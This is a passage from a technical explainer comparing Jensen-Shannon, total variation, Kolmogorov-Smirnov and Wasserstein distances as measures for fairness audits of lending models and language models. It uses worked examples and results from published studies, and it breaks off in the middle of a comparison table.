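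JS distances fit into a Hilbert space, which also makes them suitable for mapping methods that turn a table of distances into a picture. The best-known method, classical multidimensional scaling, can reproduce them exactly if it has enough dimensions. For distances that do not fit into such a space, *Wasserstein Wormhole* (2024) cites earlier work showing that the method becomes less accurate as the number of dimensions grows.

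JS can also be used in kernel methods, which are learning algorithms that need only a measure of similarity between examples, as long as it behaves like an inner product in a Hilbert space. In *Hilbertian Metrics and Positive Definite Kernels on Probability Measures*, Hein and Bousquet tested similarity measures derived from JS and from TV on four classification tasks. They treated each document or image as a distribution, for example of words or colours, and compared the results with those from a plain similarity measure that multiplies the raw frequencies. The table gives the percentage of test examples classified incorrectly.

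| Task | From JS | From TV | Raw frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 1.36 | 1.79 | 1.98 |
| Web pages | 4.52 | 4.64 | 7.49 |
| Photographs | 15.71 | 12.50 | 30.00 |
| Handwritten digits | 8.17 | 7.87 | 9.02 |

JS did better on text and TV on images, mostly by small margins. The tasks were unrelated to fairness, but the results suggest that an auditor who wants to cluster or classify interventions would lose little by choosing either.

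### Which other measures fit on such a map

Hein and Bousquet list the square root of TV among the measures that fit into a Hilbert space, but the square root can't be read directly in percentage points, as TV can. Neither KL nor its square root fits, because distances in a Hilbert space are the same in both directions and KL is not.

Whether Wasserstein distance can be treated as Euclidean distance between points depends on the outputs. When the outputs are scores on a line, W1 is like TV in that only its square root can be treated this way. The Wasserstein-2 distance (W2) needs no such change. Suppose that an auditor has scores for 100 applicants under each setting and sorts each list from lowest to highest. W2 is the square root of the average squared difference between scores at the same position in the two lists, so each list serves as a set of coordinates, up to a constant factor.

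This no longer works for outputs with several dimensions. For example, an auditor might turn each text that a language model writes into a list of several hundred numbers representing its meaning, and compare two clouds of such points. Comparing 50 names would require solving 1,225 separate transport problems, one for each pair. Mérigot, Delalande and Chazal (2019) note that Wasserstein distances are not Hilbertian in general, so standard machine-learning algorithms cannot readily use them. They propose an approximate method that places each distribution in a Hilbert space, which takes less computation but distorts the distances. JS does not have this limitation because it ignores the positions of the outputs.

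### Objections

JS has no everyday unit. It is most naturally expressed as a share of the information in one coin toss, but this can mislead because JS grows roughly with the square of the difference in probabilities. If a lender approves 57.5% of applications that say "man" and 42.5% of those that say "woman", JS is 0.011, only 1.6% of its maximum. Most people would consider a gap of 15 percentage points to be more than 1.6% of the worst possible case. Approval rates of 80% and 30%, the example from Amazon's manual, give a JS of 0.133, or 19% of the maximum. An auditor who reports JS should therefore report the probabilities as well.

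The symmetry of JS is a drawback when one distribution is the reference. For the applicant with a weak file, KL(P, Q) is six times its value in the main lending example, but JS is only about twice as large. JS also stops growing once the two distributions share no outcomes, however far apart the outputs are.

The most avoidable problem is confusion about which number a report contains. Researchers publish JS values on several scales, and the lender's result looks different on each:

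| Version | Lender's value | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| JS divergence, natural logarithms | 0.0078 | 0.693 |
| JS divergence, base-2 logarithms | 0.0113 | 1 |
| JS distance, natural logarithms | 0.0884 | 0.833 |
| JS distance, base-2 logarithms | 0.106 | 1 |
| Endres and Schindelin's metric, natural logarithms | 0.125 | 1.177 |

AWS's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence (JS)*, a manual page for its bias-detection tool, uses natural logarithms. Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *GEMCo*, use base-2 logarithms to compare role-played and specially written counselling emails with real ones. They report a JS of 0.0035 for the counsellors' strategies, which would be 0.0024 with natural logarithms, and judge it against the noise floor of the real emails. Endres and Schindelin's metric is the square root of twice the JS divergence, so it is √2 times the JS distance.

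Software adds to the confusion between the Jensen-Shannon divergence and its square root. ELKI, a data-mining library, has a separate function for each. In Smile, a machine-learning library, the function "JensenShannonDistance" returns the square root, although most of its description is about the divergence.

Confusing the JS divergence with its square root, the JS distance, can reverse an audit's verdict. If the auditor sets a tolerance of 0.05, the lender passes on the divergence (0.0078) but fails on the distance (0.088). For a model that only approves or rejects, a tolerance of 0.05 on the divergence allows a gap in approval rates of up to about 31 percentage points, while the same tolerance on the distance allows only about 7. A report should therefore state the base of the logarithm and whether the figure is the divergence or the distance.

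## The case for total variation distance

TV distance has the everyday unit that KL and JS lack. The lender's 0.10 means that no event is more than 10 percentage points likelier under one gender setting than under the other. An event is any set of outcomes, so "approval" is one and "anything except approval" is another. With three outcomes, six events can differ:

| Event | "Man" | "Woman" | Difference |
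|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Review | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Approval | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Rejection or review | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Rejection or approval | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Review or approval | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.1 |

An auditor can find the largest gap without listing every event, because it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in outcome probabilities. The event that most favours "man" contains every outcome that is likelier with "man" and none that is likelier with "woman", so its gap is the total of these excesses. Since each setting's probabilities add up to 1, the excesses in favour of "woman" have the same total, and each total is half the sum of the absolute differences. For the lender, each total is 0.1.

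The shortcut for computing total variation distance (TV) matters when there are many outcomes. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) describe an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups, which a credit card company used to decide which card to show each visitor. Those groups can be combined into more than 70 billion billion events, but computing TV takes only 66 subtractions. TV covers every combination, including those no auditor would think to check, and nothing the company does with the groups afterwards can increase it.

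Comparing only approval rates can miss a difference that TV includes. In the earlier example of a lender with four outcomes, changing an applicant's race moved 0.1 of probability from a large loan to a small one. The chance of approval is the same for both races, but TV is 0.10.

### Yes-or-no decisions

If a model only approves or rejects, TV is the absolute difference between two approval rates. When the rates belong to two groups of people, this is the demographic parity gap, a common fairness measure. In the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues, changing the neighbourhood's details lowered Llama-3.1-8B's denial rate for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York by 20.7 percentage points, so TV is 0.207. This figure compares two versions of the same applications rather than two groups, but the calculation is the same.

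Dwork and colleagues use TV to extend the idea to any number of outcomes. A model satisfies their version of parity up to a tolerance ε if the TV distance between two groups' average output distributions is at most ε. They warn that parity is not enough to ensure fairness. In one of their examples, auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates, but the firms take less care to invite the strongest ones. The interview rates can still match exactly, which makes every distance between the two groups' outcome distributions zero.

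### Guessing the setting

TV also has a reading in the guessing game from the last section. JS is how much the colleague learns from one output on average, and TV determines how often she can be right. Her best strategy is to name the setting under which the output is likelier: "man" after an approval, "woman" after a rejection, and either one after a review. She is then right with probability ½ (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.55. In general, her best possible success rate is

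(1 + TV) / 2

This is 50% when the two distributions are identical and 100% when they share no outcomes.

The success rate does not show how strong the evidence is in any one case. It is 55% for both of the last section's lenders with a TV of 0.10, although their JS values differ about fourteenfold.

Unlike KL, TV isn't additive over repeated outputs. If the colleague sees two independent outputs from the same setting of the original lender, TV rises from 0.10 to 0.15, and her best success rate rises from 55% to 57.5%.

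### Balanced error rate

In real data, the groups are rarely the same size. If 90% of applicants are men, someone who always guesses "man" is right 90% of the time without looking at the outputs. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) therefore uses the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two groups. Always guessing "man" is wrong for 0% of men and 100% of women, so its balanced error rate is 50%.

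In *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) prove that the lowest balanced error anyone can achieve is

(1 − TV) / 2

For the lender, the best rule is to guess "woman" after a rejection and "man" otherwise. This rule is wrong for 20% of the "man" outputs and 70% of the "woman" outputs, so its balanced error, the average of the two, is 45%. The balanced error equals the ordinary error rate when the two groups are equally common.

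Both results compare groups as they appear in a model's input data, without changing the protected feature. Feldman and colleagues imagine that Alice uses an algorithm to make decisions, and Bob must check those decisions without seeing the algorithm. If Bob cannot predict people's race from the data Alice uses, no algorithm that uses only that data can treat the races very differently. This covers every model Alice might build from that data, whereas a feature intervention tests only the one she has.

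The theorem also helps when a model's outputs are too varied to list. Del Barrio and colleagues consider TV the natural distance for fairness but find it hard to compute. The formula would need the probability of every possible letter a language model could write. An auditor can instead train a classifier to guess the gender setting from the letter and test it on new letters. If its balanced error is 40%, TV is at least 0.20, apart from sampling error, because the best possible classifier would do at least as well. A poor classifier gives a low estimate, so a classifier's failure to guess the setting is weak evidence of equal treatment. Feldman and colleagues likewise note that a better classifier is a more sensitive detector.

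### Rare outcomes and ratios

Suppose a lender approves 2% of applications with "man" and 1% with "woman". The total variation distance is 0.01, the same as for approval rates of 51% and 50%, although "man" doubles the chance of a loan in the first case. Out of 10,000 applications, the lender would approve 200 with "man" and 100 with "woman".

Dwork and colleagues weighed TV against a measure based on ratios. In their framework, a regulator or another body sets a distance between any two people that reflects how different they are for the task at hand. The distance between the two people's output distributions must not exceed it. For the distance between outputs, they considered TV and the largest absolute log ratio for any outcome:

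D∞(P, Q) = max |ln [P(x) / Q(x)]|

For the original lender, the log ratio is 0.405 for rejection and 0.223 for approval, so D∞ is 0.405.

"Fairness Through Awareness" suggests that D∞ may be better than TV because TV never exceeds 1, so a regulator would have to fit the distances between people into a scale from 0 to 1, with very different people close to 1. D∞ has no upper limit. A distance of 0.1 between two people allows the probability of any outcome to differ by a factor of up to about 1.1, and a distance of 3 allows a factor of up to about 20, so the rule loosens gradually as people become less alike. The paper's argument doesn't mention rare outcomes, though D∞ is more sensitive to them than TV.

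Some results in "Fairness Through Awareness" (Dwork et al., 2012) favour TV. If distances between people are at most 1, the paper calculates exactly how large a gap between two groups its framework permits under TV. Under D∞, it proves only an upper bound. Developers can enforce the fairness condition exactly with either measure, because both make finding the best fair model a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem.

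The table compares the two measures, and the ratio of approval rates, for lenders that only approve or reject.

| Approved with "woman" | Approved with "man" | TV | Ratio of approval rates | D∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 98% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

The ratio of approval rates is close to 1 in the last case, where the word "woman" doubles the chance of rejection from 1% to 2%. D∞ treats this case like the first because it covers every outcome, including rejection.

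D∞ is the stricter measure, because a small D∞ guarantees a small TV, while D∞ can be large even when TV is small. However, D∞ can depend on outcomes that almost never happen. If the chance of some outcome rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, D∞ is at least 2.3, and if an outcome is possible under only one setting, D∞ is infinite. A language model gives tiny probabilities to thousands of possible next tokens, so the largest ratio will often be for a token that it hardly ever writes.

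### The four-fifths rule

US hiring law has its own ratio test, the four-fifths rule. It comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted. OFCCP, the Labor Department office that checks federal contractors' hiring, divides the disfavoured group's selection rate by the favoured group's and compares the result with 0.80. Rates of 1% and 2% fail this test and rates of 80% and 90% pass, although the second gap is ten times as large in TV. Rates of 40% and 50% give a ratio of exactly 0.80, which passes under OFCCP's rule but fails under Feldman and colleagues' definition, because OFCCP fails only ratios below 0.80.

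The EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). Employers can still be liable for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice has very different effects on different groups, so an auditor still has reason to report the ratio without an official cut-off. The rule was written for hiring and applied to lenders only by analogy.

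An auditor can convert a TV distance into a limit on the ratio. Del Barrio and colleagues' bound implies that if the disfavoured group's selection rate is a, the ratio is at least

a / (a + TV)

To guarantee a ratio of approval rates of at least 0.80, TV must be no more than a quarter of the disfavoured group's approval rate. If the lender approves 40% of that group, TV can be as high as 0.10, but if it approves 1%, TV can be at most 0.0025. A fixed tolerance such as 0.05 is therefore too loose for rare outcomes, such as jobs at a very selective firm.

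The balanced error rate has the same weakness. With approval rates of 1% and 2%, the best guesser's balanced error is 49.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that a decision rule can fail a ratio test of any strictness while its balanced error stays as close to 50% as one likes. Feldman and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from a protected group without hiring them, which lowers the group's selection rate and makes discrimination harder to detect.

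One of Dwork and colleagues' claims about TV also fails when outcomes are rare. They state that if TV between two groups is at most ε, the groups' shares of the people who receive any given outcome also differ by at most ε. With equal numbers of men and women and approval rates of 2% for men and 1% for women, two thirds of the approved applicants are men and one third are women. The shares differ by 33 percentage points, although TV is 0.01.

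### Thresholds and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance

Many models produce a score, and the lender chooses the cut-off for approval later. In *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), who worked at the US lender Discover, explain that banks therefore assess the fairness of the whole score instead of one cut-off. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap at any threshold:

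KS(P, Q) = max |F(t) − G(t)|

Here F(t) and G(t) are the probabilities of a score of t or less under P and Q, and the maximum is over all thresholds t. KS is never larger than TV, because TV is the largest difference in probability over all events, and "a score above t" is one of those events.

TV and KS are both 0.10 for the original lender. Suppose instead that changing the gender field moved 0.1 of the probability from rejection to review and another 0.1 from approval to review. The chance of a review would rise by 20 percentage points, so TV would be 0.20. KS would be only 0.10, because no single threshold separates reviews from both approvals and rejections.

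KS is the better choice if the lender will always use a single cut-off and approve everyone above it, because KS is the largest approval gap any cut-off could produce. If the lender treats bands of scores differently, for example by sending middling scores to a human reviewer, TV is safer.

KS and TV are equal when a higher score is always stronger evidence for the same group. Miroshnikov and colleagues simulate two groups whose values on one input follow bell curves of equal width, with averages about 0.45 standard deviations apart. The score falls steadily as the input rises, so a single threshold, set at the score for the input halfway between the averages, best separates the groups. KS and TV are both 0.18, and the lowest possible balanced error is 41%.

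The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance (KS) is easier to compute from a list of scores than total variation (TV). Suppose an auditor scores 10,000 applications under two settings, without rounding, and every score differs by 0.001 between them. The two lists may have no value in common, in which case TV is 1, while KS is close to zero. To get a useful TV, the auditor has to sort the scores into bins first, and the result depends on the bins. KS needs no bins, but it works only for outcomes that have an order.

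### Two quantities called total variation

Writers on causal fairness use "total variation" for a different quantity. Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim, for example, use it for the probability of a chosen outcome in one group minus its probability in the other, which they split into parts with different causes. This difference can be negative, and its sign shows which group has the higher probability. It also covers only one outcome, so if a lender approves two races at the same rate but offers one of them smaller loans, the difference in approvals is zero while the TV distance between the offers is not. And it compares groups as observed, so it can differ from the effect of changing the feature.

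A negative "total variation" must be the signed difference, but a positive one could be either the signed difference or the distance, so an audit report should give the formula. The formula also shows whether the factor of one half is included, since some authors omit it and use a scale from 0 to 2.

### Near and distant outcomes

The main objection to TV is that it ignores how far apart the outcomes are. Moving 0.1 of probability from approval to rejection gives a TV of 0.10, and so does moving it from approval to manual review, although an applicant under review may still get the loan. When the distances between scores are meaningful, an auditor loses information by using TV.

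Many model outputs are categories with no meaningful distances between them. For example, it isn't obvious how far "White Picket Fences" is from each of the other 65 marketing groups. If an auditor numbered the groups from 1 to 66 and computed a Wasserstein distance from those numbers, renumbering the groups would change the Wasserstein distance but not TV. TV equals the Wasserstein-1 distance when every two different labels are one unit apart, so choosing TV means treating all changes of label as equally serious.

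The case for total variation distance (TV) is weaker for text, because TV ignores similarity in meaning. If changing the gender field leads a language model to write "approved" instead of "accepted", TV counts that change as much as one from "approved" to "rejected". An auditor can reduce the problem by grouping words with the same meaning before computing TV, but must then justify the grouping.

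## The case for Wasserstein distance

Unlike TV, the Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) depends on how far apart the outcomes are. We can picture the probabilities of P as piles of earth at the lender's three scores: 0.2 at rejection (score 0), 0.3 at manual review (0.5) and 0.5 at approval (1). W1 is the least work needed to turn these piles into those of Q, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the distance it moves. This is why W1 is also called the earth mover's distance.

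For the lender, 0.1 of the probability moves the whole length of the scale, from approval to rejection, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. If it had moved only as far as review, the distance would have been 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

Now suppose that review and approval trade probabilities under both settings, so that P = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and Q = (0.3, 0.4, 0.3).

| Measure | Original lender | After the trade |
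|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.0305 | 0.0305 |
| JS divergence | 0.0078 | 0.0078 |
| TV distance | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| W1 distance | 0.10 | 0.05 |

KL, JS and TV stay the same because they compare P's and Q's probabilities outcome by outcome, and the three pairs of probabilities have only changed order. W1 halves because the 0.1 now moves from review to rejection. With probability 0.1, the original model takes a loan away from the applicant, while the altered one takes away only a chance of a loan.

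W1 also has the same unit as the score. If a model predicts the probability of repayment, a W1 of 0.03 means that turning one set of predictions into the other requires changing them by an average of 3 percentage points. If a model sets interest rates, W1 is in percentage points of interest.

### Sorting the scores

In general, finding the least work means searching over all couplings, but for scores on a line it is enough to sort them. Suppose the model makes ten decisions under each setting, in exact proportion to P and Q. From lowest to highest, the scores are:

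| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Woman" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lists differ only at the third and sixth positions, by 0.5 each, so the average difference is 0.10. Moving one decision from approval to rejection would also give 0.10, so W1 is the same whether one applicant lost a loan outright or two applicants each dropped one step.

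For larger samples and continuous scores, the sorted comparison becomes an area:

W1(P, Q) = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt = ∫ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du

F(t) and G(t) are the probabilities of a score of t or less, as in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance. F⁻¹(u) is the score at rank u, where u runs from 0 to 1, so F⁻¹(0.5) is the median under P. Both integrals give the area between the two cumulative curves, the first using vertical slices and the second horizontal ones. For the original lender, the curves are 0.1 apart along the whole scale, so the area is 0.10. After the trade, they are 0.1 apart between rejection and review and coincide from review upwards, so the area is 0.05.

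### The average gap over all cut-offs

A lender that approves every score above a cut-off τ has an approval gap of |Pr(X > τ) − Pr(Y > τ)|, where X is a score from P and Y a score from Q. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, prove that for scores between 0 and 1, W1 is the average of this gap when every cut-off between 0 and 1 is equally likely:

W1(P, Q) = E |Pr(X > τ) − Pr(Y > τ)|

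A cut-off leads to different decisions for a score x under "man" and a score y under "woman" only if it falls between them, and a random cut-off does so with probability |x − y|. For any coupling, the average distance E|X − Y| is therefore the probability that a random pair of scores and a random cut-off produce different decisions.

At any cut-off, the approval rates differ by at most the share of pairs with different decisions, because every other pair adds equally to both rates. The approval gap averaged over cut-offs is therefore at most E|X − Y|. This bound holds for every coupling, including the one that minimizes E|X − Y|, so the average gap is at most W1.

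Pairing the scores under "man" and "woman" in sorted order shows that the approval gap, averaged over cut-offs, equals W1. If one pair went from approval to rejection and another went from rejection to approval at the same cut-off, the first pair would have the higher score under "man" and the lower score under "woman", which is impossible when both lists are sorted. All the changed decisions at a given cut-off therefore go the same way, so the approval gap equals the share of changed decisions. Averaged over cut-offs, that share equals the average distance between paired scores. No coupling can have a smaller average distance, so this average is W1.

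Jiang and colleagues give a shorter derivation of this result, starting from the known formula for the area between the rank curves. They also list the chance of a changed decision as a third quantity equal to the other two. An auditor can therefore read the original lender's W1 of 0.10 as an average approval gap of 10 percentage points over randomly chosen cut-offs. For this lender, the gap is 10 points at every cut-off, with approval rates of 80% and 70% if review counts as approval and 50% and 40% if it does not. After the trade, the rates are still 80% and 70% in the first case but 30% in both settings in the second.

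On a scale from 0 to 1, KS is the largest gap at any cut-off and W1 is the average gap across all cut-offs, so W1 never exceeds KS. W1 also limits how often large gaps can occur. If W1 is 0.01, the gap can reach 10 percentage points at no more than a tenth of the cut-offs.

Jiang and colleagues compare groups of people without changing a feature. They aim for a classifier whose scores have the same distribution in every group. They call this strong demographic parity, and it is equivalent to a W1 of zero. They point out that equal approval rates at one cut-off do not guarantee equal rates at another, and that developers often settle for equal average scores, a weaker condition. They chose W1 partly because it works when two samples of scores have no value in common.

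### Audits of language models

W1 suits sentiment scores because it averages over all cut-offs, and no particular score separates positive from negative writing. Huang and colleagues gave this reason for using W1 in their audit of language models, in which GPT-2's continuations about a baker and about an accountant had sentiment distributions 0.13 apart. The share of continuations counted as positive therefore differs between the two occupations by 13 percentage points, averaged over all cut-offs.

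Huang and colleagues build each comparison by listing the words that mark a group, such as "he", "husband" and "Paul" for men, and replacing each one with a counterpart from another group. The rest of the prompt stays the same. They do this for occupations, countries and people's names. One of their two summary metrics averages W1 over all pairs of groups and all sentence templates. The other compares the sentiment of all texts about one group with that of the whole set.

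Averaging over pairs can hide a large distance in one pair. Ten occupations give 45 pairs, so if one pair is 0.13 apart and the rest are identical, the average is 0.003. Huang and colleagues avoid this by applying their tolerance to every swap.

"Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation" reports considerable sentiment bias in two models trained for the study, one on news articles and one on Wikipedia. It tries to reduce the bias by training the models to have similar internal representations before and after a word in the prompt, such as a name or occupation, is swapped. When this training was pushed too far, the models began to ignore the swapped word. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the sentiment distributions would then be near zero, but the text would no longer fit the prompt, so an auditor should check text quality along with the distance.

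*Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024), which a later revision extended to newer models, uses the same measure on five models. Each model wrote about 25,000 responses to each of five sets of prompts, and a classifier scored the responses for sentiment. For three of the sets, the table gives W1 between the scores of responses to prompts that differ only in their words for a protected group.

| Model | Dialogues to summarize | Questions about gender stereotypes | Open-ended sentences |
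|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.043 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.002 | 0.137 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.008 |

The open-ended sentences follow Huang and colleagues' design, with openings such as "The man should work as" and "The woman should work as". All five models score close to zero on them. GPT-4o-mini scores 0.137 on prompts that state an opinion about a group and ask whether the model agrees, but 0.002 on summaries, so an auditor should use prompts from the setting where people will use the model.

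A low sentiment distance does not mean that the texts are alike. A model could suggest engineering for the man and nursing for the woman in equally cheerful sentences. Bouchard also compared the meaning of paired responses. For most models, the open-ended sentences had the lowest similarity of all five sets, at 0.51 to 0.57 on a measure where 1 means the same direction of meaning. He takes this as evidence of systematic differences between groups. But two answers to the same open-ended prompt would also differ, so part of the dissimilarity probably doesn't come from the swap.

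Bouchard read samples of the output and found no systematic errors in the sentiment classifier, but he did not measure how much its errors affect the distances.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, apply the approach to advice. They asked four language models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI, about four transport topics, with the user introducing themselves as one of 12 personas. They ran each combination 30 times, which gave 5,760 answers. Two other language models rated every answer from 0 to 4 on eight qualities, including caution, hedging and mention of costs. Rafe and Das then calculated Wasserstein-2 (W2) distances between the personas' ratings. Advice on congestion pricing varied most between personas, up to 1.6 times as much as advice on driving in bad weather.

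The ratings are a weak point of this audit. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two judges' agreement ranged from 0.42 for caution down to −0.35 for technical detail. The personas also combine age, gender, race and place of residence, so a distance between two of them rarely isolates one feature. Some variation in the advice may also be appropriate, since a congestion charge affects a rural driver differently from a city resident.

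### Which group the difference favours

W1 is never negative, so by itself it does not show which group is worse off. In *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, Miroshnikov and colleagues therefore split it into two parts. They sort each group's scores and compare them rank by rank. The gaps at ranks where the unprotected group has the better score make up the positive bias, and the gaps where the protected group does make up the negative bias. The two parts add up to W1.

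The positive bias minus the negative bias is the net bias, which equals the difference between the two groups' average scores. The auditor first has to say which direction is favourable. A high score is favourable if the model predicts repayment and unfavourable if it predicts default.

For the original lender, the "man" score is higher at both ranks where the lists differ, so the positive bias is 0.10 and the negative bias is zero. In an earlier example, the change from "man" to "woman" moved 0.1 of the probability from rejection to review and another 0.1 from approval to review. W1 is again 0.10, but it now consists of 0.05 in favour of each setting, and the net bias is zero:

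| Change from "man" to "woman" | W1 | Favours "man" | Favours "woman" | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 from approval to rejection | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 from rejection and 0.1 from approval, both to review | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

In the second case, "woman" has the higher approval rate if the lender counts reviews as approvals, and "man" does if it doesn't. An auditor who compared only the average scores would find no difference, and one who reported only W1 would miss that the direction of the gap depends on the lender's cut-off.

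Miroshnikov and colleagues also use the split to find where a gap comes from. They measure how much each input contributes to the scores, then compute the distance between the groups' contributions, split by direction. This shows a lender which inputs push the gap towards one group and which push it back. Miroshnikov and colleagues developed the method to compare groups in the data, but the calculation is the same when an auditor scores the same applicants under two settings.

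### Small losses for everyone and large losses for a few

W1 is an average, so different patterns of harm can produce the same value. Suppose two versions of a model both give all 10,000 applicants a score of 1 when the gender field is "man". Changing the field to "woman" lowers every score to 0.99 in one version. In the other, it lowers 100 scores to 0 and leaves the remaining 9,900 unchanged, so W1 is 0.01 in both cases.

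| Measure | Everyone loses 0.01 | 1% lose everything |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| W2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| KS | 1 | 0.01 |
| TV | 1 | 0.01 |

If the score sets a price, and each hundredth of a point costs the applicant the same amount, the total loss is the same in both versions, and W1 correctly treats them as equal. If the lender approves scores above 0.5, the first version harms nobody and the second denies 100 people a loan. TV and KS instead rate the first version as worse. They reach their maximum there because a cut-off of 0.995 would approve every "man" application and no "woman" application.

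W2 squares the differences before averaging them, so a few large losses weigh more than many small ones. W2 is ten times as large in the second version. However, it lacks W1's link with approval gaps. Franks and Miroshnikov (2025) note in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* that this link makes W1 special among the Wasserstein distances.

An auditor can keep W1 and add a second figure, such as the share of ranks at which the score falls by more than 0.05. That share is zero in the first version and 1% in the second. For the first version, W1 alone gives most of the relevant information, because the loss is uniform and the average therefore equals the loss at every rank.

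### The cut-off in use

W1 averages the gap in approval rates over all cut-offs, so it may be small even when the gap at the lender's own cut-off is large. Suppose a lender approves scores above 0.60, and changing "man" to "woman" lowers the scores of 5% of applicants from 0.61 to 0.59. The approval rate falls by 5 percentage points, but W1 is only 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.01 would pass the model. An auditor could also wrongly fail a model if W1 is large because of differences among applicants whose scores are too low for approval.

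Franks and Miroshnikov answer this by giving each cut-off a weight that reflects how likely the lender is to use it:

weighted gap = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| μ(dt)

Here μ is a probability distribution over cut-offs. If all cut-offs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the formula gives W1. If the lender has chosen a single cut-off, the formula gives the ordinary approval gap there. If the lender in the example is equally likely to use any cut-off between 0.55 and 0.65, the 5-point gap applies to a fifth of that range, so the weighted gap is 0.01, ten times W1.

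The formula also works with other ways of comparing the two rates. Franks and Miroshnikov mention the absolute logarithm of the ratio between them, which would make the measure more sensitive when approvals are rare, as with the lender that approves 2% of "man" and 1% of "woman" applications. The weights give the auditor more discretion, and a lender could choose a range that leaves out its worst gaps, so it is best to fix the weights before anyone sees the results.

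### Distances between labels and texts

W1 needs a ground distance, a rule for how far apart any two outcomes are. When the output is a probability of repayment, subtraction is an obvious rule. The choice is less obvious for the lender's three outcomes, because placing review halfway between rejection and approval is a judgement. If reviewers eventually approve 80% of the files they see, a score of 0.8 would describe review better than 0.5. The original lender's W1 would stay at 0.10, but the value after the trade would be 0.08 instead of 0.05.

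Ordered answers are a middle case between unordered categories and numerical measurements. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models' answers with those of human survey respondents on a scale from 1 to 10. It uses W1 because KL and JS treat a move to the next answer like a move to the opposite end. On this scale, W1 is the sum of the gaps between the two cumulative distributions at answers 1 to 9, and dividing by 9 gives a figure between 0 and 1. If everyone's answer shifts one step in the same direction, the result is 0.11. The calculation assumes that every step is the same size, although people may see a bigger difference between 5 and 6, where disagreement turns into agreement, than between 8 and 9.

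For free text, the ground distance can come from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) uses them to compare human-written biographies with generated ones. Its measure is a form of W2, with the squared distance between embeddings as the penalty for matching two biographies. Finding the exact minimum total penalty is slow for large sets, so the calculation includes an extra term that favours spreading each text's probability over many partners. This makes it faster and more stable, but the result is approximate, and two identical sets can have a nonzero distance.

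Distance between embeddings is a questionable ground distance for fairness, because it may not reflect the differences that matter. Two loan letters that are identical except for the words "approved" and "declined" may lie close together, while two approvals in different styles may lie far apart.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that two other ready-made measures, sentiment and word overlap, cannot tell a harmless rewording from a difference in substance. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and one of the training methods they tried penalizes the JS divergence between the next-token distributions under the two prompts in a pair. They consider this too strict, because it also penalizes a model for writing "she" instead of "he".

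Demir and colleagues prefer to reduce each answer to one number with a reward model, a second network that learns from human preferences to rate answers. An auditor could compute W1 from such ratings without choosing a distance between texts, but the ratings can be biased. They found that their reward model rated the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person. To correct for this, they rate both sets of answers under the same prompt, after changing the gendered or racial words in the answers to match it.

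Their preferred training method then brings the average ratings for the two prompts together. In Miroshnikov and colleagues' terms, this removes the net bias but can leave W1 above zero. For example, a model could give men a mixture of excellent and poor answers and women consistently middling ones, with the same average rating for both.

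## When the two distributions barely overlap

Once the auditor has chosen a ground distance, W1 can measure how far apart two distributions are even when they share no outcomes. KL, JS and TV compare the distributions outcome by outcome, so they can reach their extreme values as soon as the outcomes under one setting no longer occur under the other. The table gives all four measures for five pairs of score distributions.

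| Scores under the two settings | KL | JS | TV | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.50; all at 0.51 | infinite | 0.693 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All at 0.10; all at 0.90 | infinite | 0.693 | 1 | 0.80 |
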